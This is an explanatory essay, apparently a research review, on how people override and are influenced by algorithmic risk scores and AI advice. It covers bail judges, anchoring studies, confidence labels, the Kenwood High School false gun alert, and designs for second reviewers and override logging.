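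In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied selective adherence in the Netherlands, meaning the tendency to follow advice more often when it matches a group stereotype. They found it in an experiment with about 900 people, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find it when they repeated the experiment with more than 1,300 civil servants.

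The researchers ran the second experiment shortly after a national childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but selective adherence might also be weaker among officials in general, or the earlier result might have been partly due to chance.

Stevenson and Doleac cite a related experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in which practising judges read descriptions of invented cases. Adding a risk assessment widened the gap between the sentences they gave richer and poorer defendants, possibly because it brought to mind negative stereotypes about poverty.

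### Leaning towards caution

Kentucky's judges were often stricter than the recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), if they had followed every recommendation, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have been 37 percentage points higher. The US federal probation officers who changed risk levels were also stricter, almost always raising them.

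Fear of blame probably explains some of this. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A recommendation can make leniency safer for the judge even if it adds no information about the defendant. Judges in Kentucky had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law changed, but Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

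Virginia had a separate risk score for sex offenders. The guidelines used it only to allow longer sentences for people with high scores, yet its use reduced average sentences by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer giving a short sentence when they could point to a low score.

Some caution is sensible in a rescue, but the threshold for searching may already include it. Suppose a team treats a missed victim as nine times as bad as a needless search, and therefore searches wherever the probability of a victim is above 0.10. If an operator thinks the probability at one spot is 0.06 but enters 0.12 to be safe, the operator counts the same caution twice, and the team searches a spot it should have left alone. The expected harm of searching there is equivalent to 0.94 needless searches, compared with 0.54 (9 × 0.06) for not searching.

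### Different people, different years

Judges can use the same kind of risk score very differently. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey in which half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent risk score, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." In *Judging Risk* (2020), a study of how decision-makers use these tools, Garrett and Monahan identify inconsistent use as a central problem.

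Differences between places can be large. *Justice on a Budget* reports that in 2018, courts in Boyd County, Kentucky, released 17% of defendants before trial without financial conditions, while courts in neighbouring Lawrence County released 65%. The gap may partly reflect different mixes of defendants rather than inconsistency, but it is hard to believe that defendants in neighbouring counties differ enough to explain all of it.

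Judges' responses to risk scores also change over time. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the Kentucky law's initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, as judges returned to their old habits. In Virginia, the share of low-risk defendants who avoided jail or prison fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. A defendant's chances therefore depended partly on how long the tool had been in use. Judges may have lost interest, or may have decided from experience that the scores weren't useful.

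The study of eardrum photographs provides some evidence that one person might treat the same case differently on another day, which these figures don't measure. Doctors in the study sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the second reading, even when the AI's answer was also right.

Overrides can also vary systematically. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines whether child-abuse hotline workers' agreement with a risk score depends on their experience. If it does, a team could identify who tends to disagree with the score and check whether they are right.

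### A visiting team's drone

There is much less evidence about overrides of reliability estimates themselves. In the rescue study by Wilchek and colleagues, trust scores varied with whether participants had chosen cautious or trusting settings. This partly measures variation between operators, but it doesn't show how much their overrides would differ if they all started from the same score.

Software can also record an operator's distrust of a new tool or an outside team as if it were evidence of unreliability. Suppose a local drone and a visiting team's drone each report ten possible victims, and eight of each ten are real. The operator trusts the local crew and has all ten of its reports checked. Eight are confirmed, so the local drone's reliability is 8/10, or 0.80. The operator doubts the visitors and has only five of their reports checked, of which four are real. If the software counts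 the other five as uncertain, the visiting drone's reliability is 4/10, or 0.40.

The two drones are equally good, and the operator never typed in a number. But anyone who looks at the scores will conclude that the visitors' drone is half as reliable, and the operator will feel justified in doubting it. If the operator also enters those doubts as five negative reports, the visitors' score falls to 4/15, or 0.27.

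If the software filters out any source with a reliability below 0.5, the five unchecked reports disappear from the shared picture, although four of them are real. The bias against the visitors then harms the people trapped in the area that the visitors are searching.

Researchers could test for bias by showing operators identical recordings with identical scores and changing only the name of the team that flew the drone. If operators gave lower values to the outside team, the name must have caused the difference. Showing some of the recordings again a week later would reveal how often operators give the same recording a different value.

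## Does seeing the computed score weaken the person's own judgement?

Seeing a computed score can also distort an operator's own opinion. This matters because an override corrects the system only if the person's view contains information of its own. Suppose a team leader who looked only at the rubble would put the chance of a victim under a slab at 0.80, while the drone's software puts it at 0.20. The leader sees the 0.20 first, moves towards it and reports 0.50. A colleague who takes this for an independent opinion and averages it with the drone's number gets 0.35. The drone's number has three quarters of the weight in that average, although the colleague meant to give it half. This is correlation neglect again, but the overlap is hidden because the leader's report already includes the drone's number.

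Psychologists call this effect anchoring: people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have already seen. Moving towards a score can be reasonable, because the score may contain information that the leader lacks. It does harm when the score is wrong, or when somebody later treats the leader's estimate as an independent second opinion.

### How hard a number pulls

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI's estimates influenced 28 pathology experts. The experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with the AI's percentage on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. In the second round's estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's number had a weight of 0.44. The AI's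 weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it.

These figures probably overstate the anchoring. If an expert carelessly says 60% when the truth is 40%, their second estimate will tend to be nearer 40%, and so nearer the AI's 38%, even if they never see the AI's number. No group judged the images twice without the AI, so the study can't show how much of the shift was caused by seeing its number. Hurried first estimates are also less exact, which could explain part of the difference between 0.41 and 0.48.

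Seeing the AI's estimate made the experts more accurate on average, reducing their typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample is above or below certain thresholds, and Rosbach and colleagues checked the estimates against one of 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved across that threshold to agree with the AI. Of those changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

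A shift in someone's estimate doesn't always change their decision. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports that trainee radiologists gave higher likelihood scores when an AI assisted them, but that the AI had no significant effect on the final risk categories.

### Confidently wrong and hesitantly right

Many systems display a confidence level next to an answer, which can also influence people's judgement. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles.

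In eight puzzles, the AI's advice was either right and labelled high confidence or wrong and labelled low confidence. In seven, these labels were reversed, and in the other five the advice was labelled medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the quality of the advice and by only 2 points when it didn't.

The study reports the errors as odds ratios. Converted into approximate shares, they look like this:

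| First answer | AI's advice | Confidence shown | Share who ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | High | About a third |
| Right | Wrong | Low | About one in eight |
| Wrong | Right | High | A little over a third |
| Wrong | Right | Low | About six in seven |

About a third of people who had worked out the right answer before seeing the advice gave it up when the advice was confident but wrong. Low confidence did more harm, since most people who were wrong ignored correct advice when it was hesitant.

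It was reasonable for participants to rely on the labels, since nobody had told them that the labels were unreliable and it usually makes sense to listen more to a confident adviser. But the high and low labels matched the quality of the advice in only 8 of 15 cases, barely better than chance. A weakness of the study is that everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles, if those with misleading labels also had more tempting wrong answers.

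People can learn to correct a misleading score if they get quick feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour of dot on a screen. The numbers of dots were equal, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. A rescue leader gets quick feedback far fewer than 50 times a day, and may never find out whether the detections they dismissed were real.

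### Eight operators with the same mistake

Asking several people is a common way to guard against one person's error, but it works badly if they have all seen the same wrong score. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) put 17 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a drone flight over dimly lit countryside. As each object came into view, a marker turned red if the AI classed it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew the AI made mistakes. They had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

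The participants worked alone, and the researchers later combined their answers into simulated teams. When the AI was right, a majority vote of eight people was right 99% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the vote was right 42.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing and slightly worse than the average individual's 43.5%.

Across all the dimly lit trials, individuals were right about 84% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority vote of eight people, with ties settled by coin toss, would have been right about 99% of the time, but it was right only 89% of the time. The gap between trials with right and wrong cues suggests that the AI caused most of the shared errors, though some objects may have been hard for everybody. A real team could have talked, and one member might have persuaded the others to look again, or the majority might have silenced the one person who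 was right.

When the AI was wrong, the operators' confidence was a weak guide to whether their own answers were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.158, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even answers given with very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time. Giving confident operators more weight in the vote raised its accuracy from 42.6% to 54.4%.

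The operators' brains may still have held some of the lost information. A program that classified the objects from recordings of brain activity, combined across eight operators, was right 68.3% of the time when the AI was wrong. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that people's visual systems had registered the object correctly before the AI's cue swayed their decision. That's plausible, but the evidence comes from 17 people and an analysis done after the experiment.

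An AI may also affect how confident people feel in general. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI still felt more confident after they stopped working with it.

### Knowing when you are right

Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which a person's or machine's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. One measure is the AUC, which the probation studies used for risk levels. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 again means no better than chance.

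An adviser who is always "80% sure" and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that engineers can often correct poor calibration afterwards by converting the scores. Poor sensitivity is harder to correct without changing the model.

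Sensitivity can make a less accurate adviser more useful. Suppose a leader judges 100 possible victims and would be right about 76 of them alone. Adviser A is right about 80 and always equally confident. Adviser B is right about only 70, but is sure of itself in 50 cases and unsure in the other 50:

| | B is sure (50 cases) | B is unsure (50 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser B alone | 48 | 22 | 70 |
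| Leader alone | 38 | 38 | 76 |
| Leader who follows B only when B is sure | 48 | 38 | 86 |

The leader cannot tell adviser A's good advice from the bad, so the best policy is to follow A every time, which gives 80 right answers. Adviser B is wrong more often, but the leader gets 86 right answers with B's advice. On the measure above, sensitivity is about 0.81 for B and 0.5 for A.

The advantage depends on the leader's own ability. A leader who was right only 40% of the time would do best by always following the adviser, which would give 80 right answers with A and 70 with B. In this example, B becomes the better choice once the leader is right more than 64% of the time. Li and Steyvers derive the same pattern mathematically: the adviser's accuracy matters most when the person is weak, and its sensitivity matters more as the person improves.

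The advantage can also disappear if the same cases are hard for both the leader and B. Suppose 46 of the leader's 76 right answers come when B is sure and 30 when B is unsure. Following B only when it is sure then gives 48 + 30 = 78 right answers, and adviser A is better again. At a collapsed building, dust that makes the detector unsure may well make the leader's judgement less accurate too.

Li and Steyvers tested their theory by pairing image classifiers with people who had already labelled the same kind of pictures. Pairs were more accurate when either the classifier or the person had greater sensitivity. However, a computer chose between the two answers, using the rates at which each was right at each level of confidence. A leader would have to learn those rates from experience.

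The drone study shows how an AI can impair the human judgement that is meant to correct it. An operator's override is most useful to colleagues if the operator's confidence indicates when to trust it. If a wrong cue makes operators confident in a wrong answer, their colleagues can't use that confidence to tell that the answer is unreliable.

### Judging before or after seeing the score

People may be able to protect their judgement by forming it before they see the score. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) compared an AI whose cue appeared at once with one whose cue appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later. When the cue was wrong, individuals were right 50.2% of the time with the instant cue and 61.1% with the delayed one. Simulated teams of eight, which gave more weight to faster answers, were right 74.1% of the time with the instant cue and 100% with the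 delayed one. With the delay, people seem to have made fewer of the same mistakes, so adding more people helped more.

The delay may not be the reason, because the slower AI was also more accurate (90% compared with 78%), which could have changed how people treated it. With 150 trials for each AI, the slower one would have given only about 15 wrong cues, so the 100% figure is based on very few objects. This study again had 17 participants, with the same average age and number of women as the 2025 study, so it may not be an independent test. It gives no figure for how well the operators' confidence tracked their accuracy.

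*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tests the effect of order more cleanly, though without AI scores. Participants saw an arbitrary number either before or after some background information, then estimated a quantity. Seeing the number after the information reduced its influence but didn't remove it. Those participants' estimates were about 68% of the way from the number to the true value, compared with 51% for participants who saw the number first. If the number were 0.20 and the true value 0.80, the estimates would be 0.61 and 0.51.

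People who commit to an answer before getting advice also know how sure they were of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered alone and then saw an AI's answer. When the two differed, participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, but 36% of the time if they had been most confident. This is a sensible way to choose if their initial confidence was a good guide to whether they were right.

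### Being told only that the system is unsure

A display can also withhold the system's answer and just say that it needs a person to decide. The main early experiment is Bondi, Koster and colleagues' *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). It used photographs from wildlife cameras, which often fire when no animal is there. Software sorted the pictures and deferred to people on those where it was unsure. The researchers showed 198 people 80 of these pictures each, choosing them so that the software's best guess was right for half. The displays varied from picture to picture:

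| What people saw with the picture | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Only that the software had deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the software's guess | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

People did best when a message told them that the software had deferred to them but they couldn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, but the experiment didn't test this. Showing the prediction without the message raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to be right about the pictures that the software got right, so a correct prediction could improve their accuracy less.

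Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less reassuring result with 259 clinicians. Each read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. After three cases without AI, some clinicians saw the AI's score for every condition. For others, the screen replaced the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with "the model defers to you". The results for the affected conditions were:

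| | No AI | Score shown, usually wrong | Score withheld, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those scores. They may have read the message as a hint that the condition was absent, although they had to tick a box confirming that it was not. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed barely more treatments than they had without AI, but they also differed from the other clinicians in age and training.

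The wildlife experiment had one question per picture, so people who saw the message had no other question to turn to. A rescue screen is more like the clinicians' screen. If it shows scores for three slabs and "unsure" for a fourth, a leader might assume the fourth is the least likely place to find someone.

### What hiding the score costs

Hiding a score protects people from its errors but also takes away its information. In the wildlife experiment, the software's guess was right only half the time. If right guesses had still helped and wrong guesses had still hurt by the same amounts, showing the guess would have helped overall once it was right for more than about 63% of the pictures. Most systems in use are more accurate than that. The AI in the eardrum study, for example, was right 95% of the time, and hiding its answers would have left the junior residents at 54% accuracy instead of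 87%.

Some arithmetic shows how bad a score must be before its pull does harm. Suppose a leader gives the score a weight of *w* and their own estimate the rest. If the two have unrelated errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, seeing the score reduces the leader's average squared error as long as

system's squared error / leader's squared error < (2 − w) / w

With the pathologists' weight of 0.44, the limit is about 3.5, so the score would help even if its squared error were three times the leader's. The limit is lower when the score and the leader err for the same reasons, as they often do. The rule covers only the leader's own estimate. A colleague who wants a second opinion may still do better with a less accurate estimate from someone who hasn't seen the score.

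Forming a view first also takes time. In the 2026 drone study, the delayed cue arrived between one third and two thirds of the way through the answering time. If a leader spends 20 seconds on each of 60 detections before seeing any scores, the first look takes 20 minutes, and the leader can't use the scores to decide which slab to check first. Weather forecasters in the NOAA tests already needed nearly three minutes for each severe thunderstorm forecast, and an extra step could delay a warning.

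People under time pressure may also need the protection more. The pathologists relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds. When it led them to the wrong side of the threshold, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the time limit.

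## How can an override be designed to keep the corrections and limit the harm?

Designers decide who may change a number, what those people must record and who hears about the change. It is easy to neglect who hears about it. In October 2025, for example, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly cancelled a false alarm about a gun, but police still handcuffed four teenagers.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

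The county's schools use software from a company called Omnilert to search camera footage for guns. On the evening of 20 October, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos with three friends while they waited for a ride home. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the four have sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers. Their lawsuit says the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the alert and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence from there:

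| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert went out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

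The police came because the principal passed on the original alert 11 minutes after the reviewers had dismissed it. The officers had not seen the cancellation. According to the teenagers' complaint, as recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn.

The order of events seems undisputed, but accounts differ on the principal's role. The lawsuit alleges that the principal failed to acknowledge the cancellation. A report by Maryland's inspector general for education, quoted in the Banner, puts more of the blame on the design. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation, and the principal noticed it only after speaking to the police. Fifteen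 people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. According to the school district, staff outside the safety department receive alerts only "for awareness purposes".

The alleged 90% was also a poor guide to whether anyone should call the police. Matthews reports that the inspector general found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required police. These figures imply that fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects required police. Some of the rest were replica guns or objects worth a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes.

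An override therefore has to reach everyone who received the number, and anyone they passed it on to. The simplest way is to change the original message. If the principal's link had opened a page marked "cancelled at 7:06", the principal could have seen the cancellation without a second message. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The inspector general also recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

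Neither step helps once the information leaves the system. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the schools lose control of an alert when police become involved. A dispatcher could address this by checking the alert's current status before sending a car.

When overrides spread quickly, mistaken ones do too. In the Waymo case, one wrong answer from a remote worker reached the car at once. If the reviewers at Kenwood had cancelled an alert about a real gun, a principal who ignored the cancellation might have saved lives. People with fresh evidence should therefore be able to reopen a cancelled alert, but they need to know that they are reopening it. In the accounts of the Kenwood case, there is no sign that the principal had any evidence beyond the footage.

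### First estimates and stated reasons

One safeguard is to ask operators for their own estimates before they see the score. The experiments on display order suggest that this reduces the score's influence on their judgment, and Green counts it among the more promising ways to improve human oversight. It also leaves a record of their independent estimates, which anyone combining them with the score needs.

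Since a first estimate takes time, a team could ask the operator for one only when the hidden score is close to the decision threshold and in a random sample of other cases. Without the random cases, the operator could infer from the request that the score was close.

Software can also require a reason that someone else could check, such as "slab covers the legs" or "dust on the lens", rather than "I don't trust this one". A specific reason shows whether to change the confidence of one detection, as with the slab, or the drone's reliability, as with the dust.

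A stated reason can also reveal double counting, but only if someone compares it with the factors the system already used. US federal probation officers recorded reasons for their overrides, and more than half of the reasons that researchers could identify concerned factors already in the score. The records helped researchers find the problem years later but didn't prevent it. A better form would show the overlap as the operator fills it in. For example, it might show next to the option "snow" that the software has already cut the score from 0.60 to 0.43 because of snow.

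The drawback is that people sometimes notice a problem before they can explain it. Stanislav Petrov was right to dismiss the Soviet missile alert, but none of his reasons identified the real fault. A form that accepted only a correct diagnosis would have blocked his override. One compromise is to accept "something is wrong, but I can't say what" and leave the estimate unchanged while someone checks it by a different method. Hurried operators may also pick whichever reason is at the top of the list, which would make the log look more informative than it is.

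### How large a change, and in which direction

A designer might limit how far one person can move an estimate. Suppose an operator may multiply or divide the odds by at most five. A score of 0.20 could then rise no higher than 0.56 and fall no lower than 0.05. This reduces the damage from an overconfident operator who wants to enter 0.95.

The same limit would block a needed correction in a true broken-leg case. If the drone's estimate is 0.90 and a rescuer lifts the slab and finds nobody, the operator could lower the estimate only to 0.64. In research on sales forecasts by Fildes and colleagues, large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. A minimum size might therefore do more good than a maximum, although some planners would no doubt inflate a 3% adjustment to 10% to meet it.

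A more sensible version limits the size of the change according to the evidence. An operator could change the odds by up to a factor of two on a hunch, by more for a reason that a colleague can check, and by any amount after looking under the slab.

Teams can also make overrides easier in one direction. If a missed victim is nine times as bad as a needless search, a rescue team might let anyone add a search but require two people to call one off. This works best when the rule applies to the decision to search and leaves the estimated probability unchanged. If operators raise the probability to be on the safe side, they count the same caution twice, because the threshold for searching already reflects how much worse it is to miss a victim.

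People may need little encouragement to be cautious. When federal probation officers changed a risk level, they almost always raised it, with poor results. Making upward changes easier would probably have led to more of these poor changes.

It also isn't always clear which direction is more cautious. At Kenwood, calling the police guarded against the danger that a student might have a gun, but it risked having armed officers confront frightened teenagers. A designer who makes one kind of override easier has to decide whose risk to prioritize.

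### When an override should end

An operator who lowers a drone's reliability because of dust on its lens wants the change to last until somebody wipes the lens. The software can do this if it stores the override separately from the drone's record. The screen shows the operator's value, 0.30, while the override is active, and the counts of confirmed and contradicted reports stay intact. When the operator marks the lens as clean, the computed value returns. The software should also label the reports that arrived during the override, since failures with a dirty lens are weak evidence of how the drone performs with a clean one.

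The override also needs a time limit, because operators forget to remove it. It could fade gradually, much as confidence fades in the simulated rescue maps of *PA-SaR*. If the gap between 0.30 and the computed 0.80 halves every ten minutes, the drone's score is 0.55 after ten minutes and 0.68 after twenty. But the score rises at that rate even if the lens is still dirty or is permanently scratched.

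The alternative is to ask the operator to renew the override. This avoids the problem that weather forecasters had in 2016, when their edits to a storm's outline disappeared without warning. But it interrupts the operator more often. An operator with 12 active overrides, each lasting ten minutes, would have to answer 72 prompts an hour. It is probably better to ask when something has visibly changed, such as when the drone has landed or a wall has fallen, and to keep the timer as a backup.

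### A second reviewer

Requiring two people to agree can prevent most bad overrides, provided they judge independently. For example, a leader might correct 60% of a detector's errors and wrongly override 12.5% of its right answers. If a second person has the same skill and unrelated errors, and the answer changes only when both want to change it, the pair would correct 36% of the detector's errors and wrongly override about 1.6% of its right answers.

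| Right answers out of 100 | Detector alone | With one reviewer | With two who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker detector | 80 | 82 | 86 |
| Stronger detector | 95 | 86 | 95 |

With the stronger detector, letting one reviewer override it alone does serious harm, and requiring a second reviewer to agree prevents that harm. But with the weaker detector, the second reviewer blocks about 5 of the 12 corrections that the first would have made alone. If those 5 corrections would have found trapped people, the higher total does not make up for missing them, which is another reason to let one person start a search.

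The benefit disappears if both reviewers make the same mistakes. In the simulated drone flights of Baker and colleagues, a majority vote of eight people was right less than half the time when all of them had seen the same wrong cue. A supervisor who reads an officer's argument before approving an override isn't independent either. Federal probation officers needed a supervisor's approval to change a risk level, and the changes still made prediction worse. A second reviewer should see the evidence before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

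A second opinion can be quick. The three people who cancelled the Kenwood alert took about two minutes, which is fast enough for many decisions but too slow for a moving car.

### Giving good operators more weight

A log can show whose overrides to trust. For each case, the software has to keep its own answer, the operator's answer and what turned out to be true. Suppose one operator has 200 cases with known outcomes:

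| | System wrong | System right |
|---|---|---|
| Operator overrode it | 6 | 12 |
| Operator let it stand | 4 | 178 |

The correction rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the false override rate is 12 out of 190, or 6.3%. This operator is therefore 9.5 times as likely to override the system when it is wrong as when it is right.

That figure is a likelihood ratio, so the software can treat an override as evidence, like the knocking under the slab. Before the override, the odds that the system is wrong are 10 to 190, or about 0.053. The override multiplies them by 9.5, which raises them to 0.5, a probability of one third. The system is still more likely to be right, so if both kinds of error are equally harmful, the software should keep its answer and perhaps request another look. But if the operator believes that someone is under a slab the system called empty, a one-in-three chance is more than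 enough reason to send a crew.

The correction rate in this calculation comes from only ten errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, so this operator could be poor at spotting errors or excellent. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either side would require about 92 errors. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 1,850 cases with known outcomes, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, more than 9,000. By then the developers may well have updated the system, and the operator may have changed too. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per bail judge and still couldn't measure most judges' performance precisely.

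Statisticians partly remedy this by starting each operator's estimated correction rate at the team's average and letting the operator's own record move it slowly. If the team corrects half of the system's errors, the software could give that average the weight of 20 imaginary errors, 10 of them corrected. An operator who has corrected 6 of 10 real errors then gets a rate of (6 + 10) / (10 + 20), or 53%, and a newcomer starts at 50%.

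A team can also collect errors faster by mixing in archived cases where it knows the system was wrong. Or it can pool override records by reason instead of by person. If 18 of the team's last 20 overrides for dust on a lens were right, the next override for that reason deserves some weight, even from someone with no track record.

All of these methods need outcomes for the cases that nobody acted on, such as the spots where an operator dismissed a detection. The team can get an unbiased estimate by checking a random tenth of those spots and counting each result ten times, but this sends crews to places where the team expects to find nobody.

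### Following whoever is more confident

Software can also choose between the person and the system case by case. The simplest rule is to follow whichever is more confident. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, tested this rule with 100 people recruited online and analysed the results of 80.

In each of 100 trials, a participant steered two simulated robots through a doorway. The robots were identical except that one responded to the controls slightly more slowly. The participant said which was quicker and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then saw an AI's answer and confidence rating and could change their mind. The simulated AI was set to be right 70% of the time, and its confidence ratings came from people who had done the task before. For about half the participants, the ratings came from people who tended to be more confident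 when they were right. For the rest, they came from people whose confidence barely indicated whether they were right.

When the person and the AI disagreed, following whichever was more confident gave better results than letting the person decide. With the better AI, this rule was right 64% of the time and the participants' final choices 60%. The paper also reports that the rule was right 75% of the time with the better AI and 70% with the worse one. It doesn't explain why it gives both 64% and 75% for the better AI, but the lower figure probably covers only disagreements. If the person and the AI were each right 70% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a rule that was right in 64% of disagreements would be right about 76% of the time overall, which is close to the reported 75%. On the same assumptions, the rule's advantage over the participants' choices would be four percentage points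 in disagreements but less than two overall.

The worse AI also misled people more. Participants with the better AI changed a wrong answer to a right one about four times as often as they changed a right answer to a wrong one. With the worse AI, the two kinds of change were almost equally common.

The rule is therefore only as good as the confidence ratings. In the quiz tournaments of Gor and colleagues, using the AI's confidence to choose between people and AI was about as good as guessing. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the person and the AI have the same information, but they rarely do when an override is useful. For example, the rule would follow a detector with 95% confidence that a spot is empty over a rescuer who is 80% sure of having heard knocking there.

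### Sending each case to the person or the system

A learned rule uses past cases to decide whether to follow the person or the AI in new ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested a basic version. It did worse than the confidence rule, probably because the person and the AI were each right about 70% of the time, so there was little for it to learn.

Override rules based on the type of case can be more effective. For example, Alur and colleagues let doctors decide for only one group of patients with internal bleeding, and Shah and colleagues sent radiologists the X-rays on which their opinion was most likely to change the decision.

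Such rules need many past cases with a record of the person's answer, the system's answer and the correct answer. They also work badly for rare exceptions, because when a rule leaves a type of case to the software, no one checks for unusual facts that would make the software's answer wrong.

### An auditor that hides weak predictions

Another approach leaves the decision with the person but hides predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the auditor, to spot cases where the first model was likely to be wrong or uncertain.

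The researchers used records from emergency departments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a hospital in Boston. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge who would return within 30 days. The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but the researchers simulated how clinicians would respond to the predictions. The simulated clinicians changed their minds only when the model rated a patient's risk higher than they had. In those cases, they always changed their minds if the patient was elderly, had many illnesses, took many medicines, or had a severe complaint, and did so 20% of the time for everyone else.

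The table gives the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The last column uses whichever of three auditors did best, so it slightly overstates performance.

| Task | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Weak predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
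| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model, seeing every prediction lowered their performance to about the model's level, and the auditor prevented nearly all of that harm. At triage, where the model was better, hiding predictions lost some of its benefit. Brown and colleagues also tested an artificial model that was right 95% of the time. At Vanderbilt's triage desk, showing all its predictions raised the AUC to 0.941, compared with 0.842 for the best auditor.

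A hospital would therefore have to know whether clinicians or the model are better at a task before using an auditor. The simulation may also exaggerate the harm at discharge, because its clinicians always followed the model for whole categories of patients, while real doctors override about half of all drug alerts. And real clinicians might infer something from a missing prediction. Those in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues missed as many needed treatments when the screen hid a wrong score as when it showed one.

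### What a model learns from its overrides

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who watch the system over time and recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. The second group may be tempted to use the first group's overrides as training data, because each override looks like an expert correction that takes no extra work to collect.

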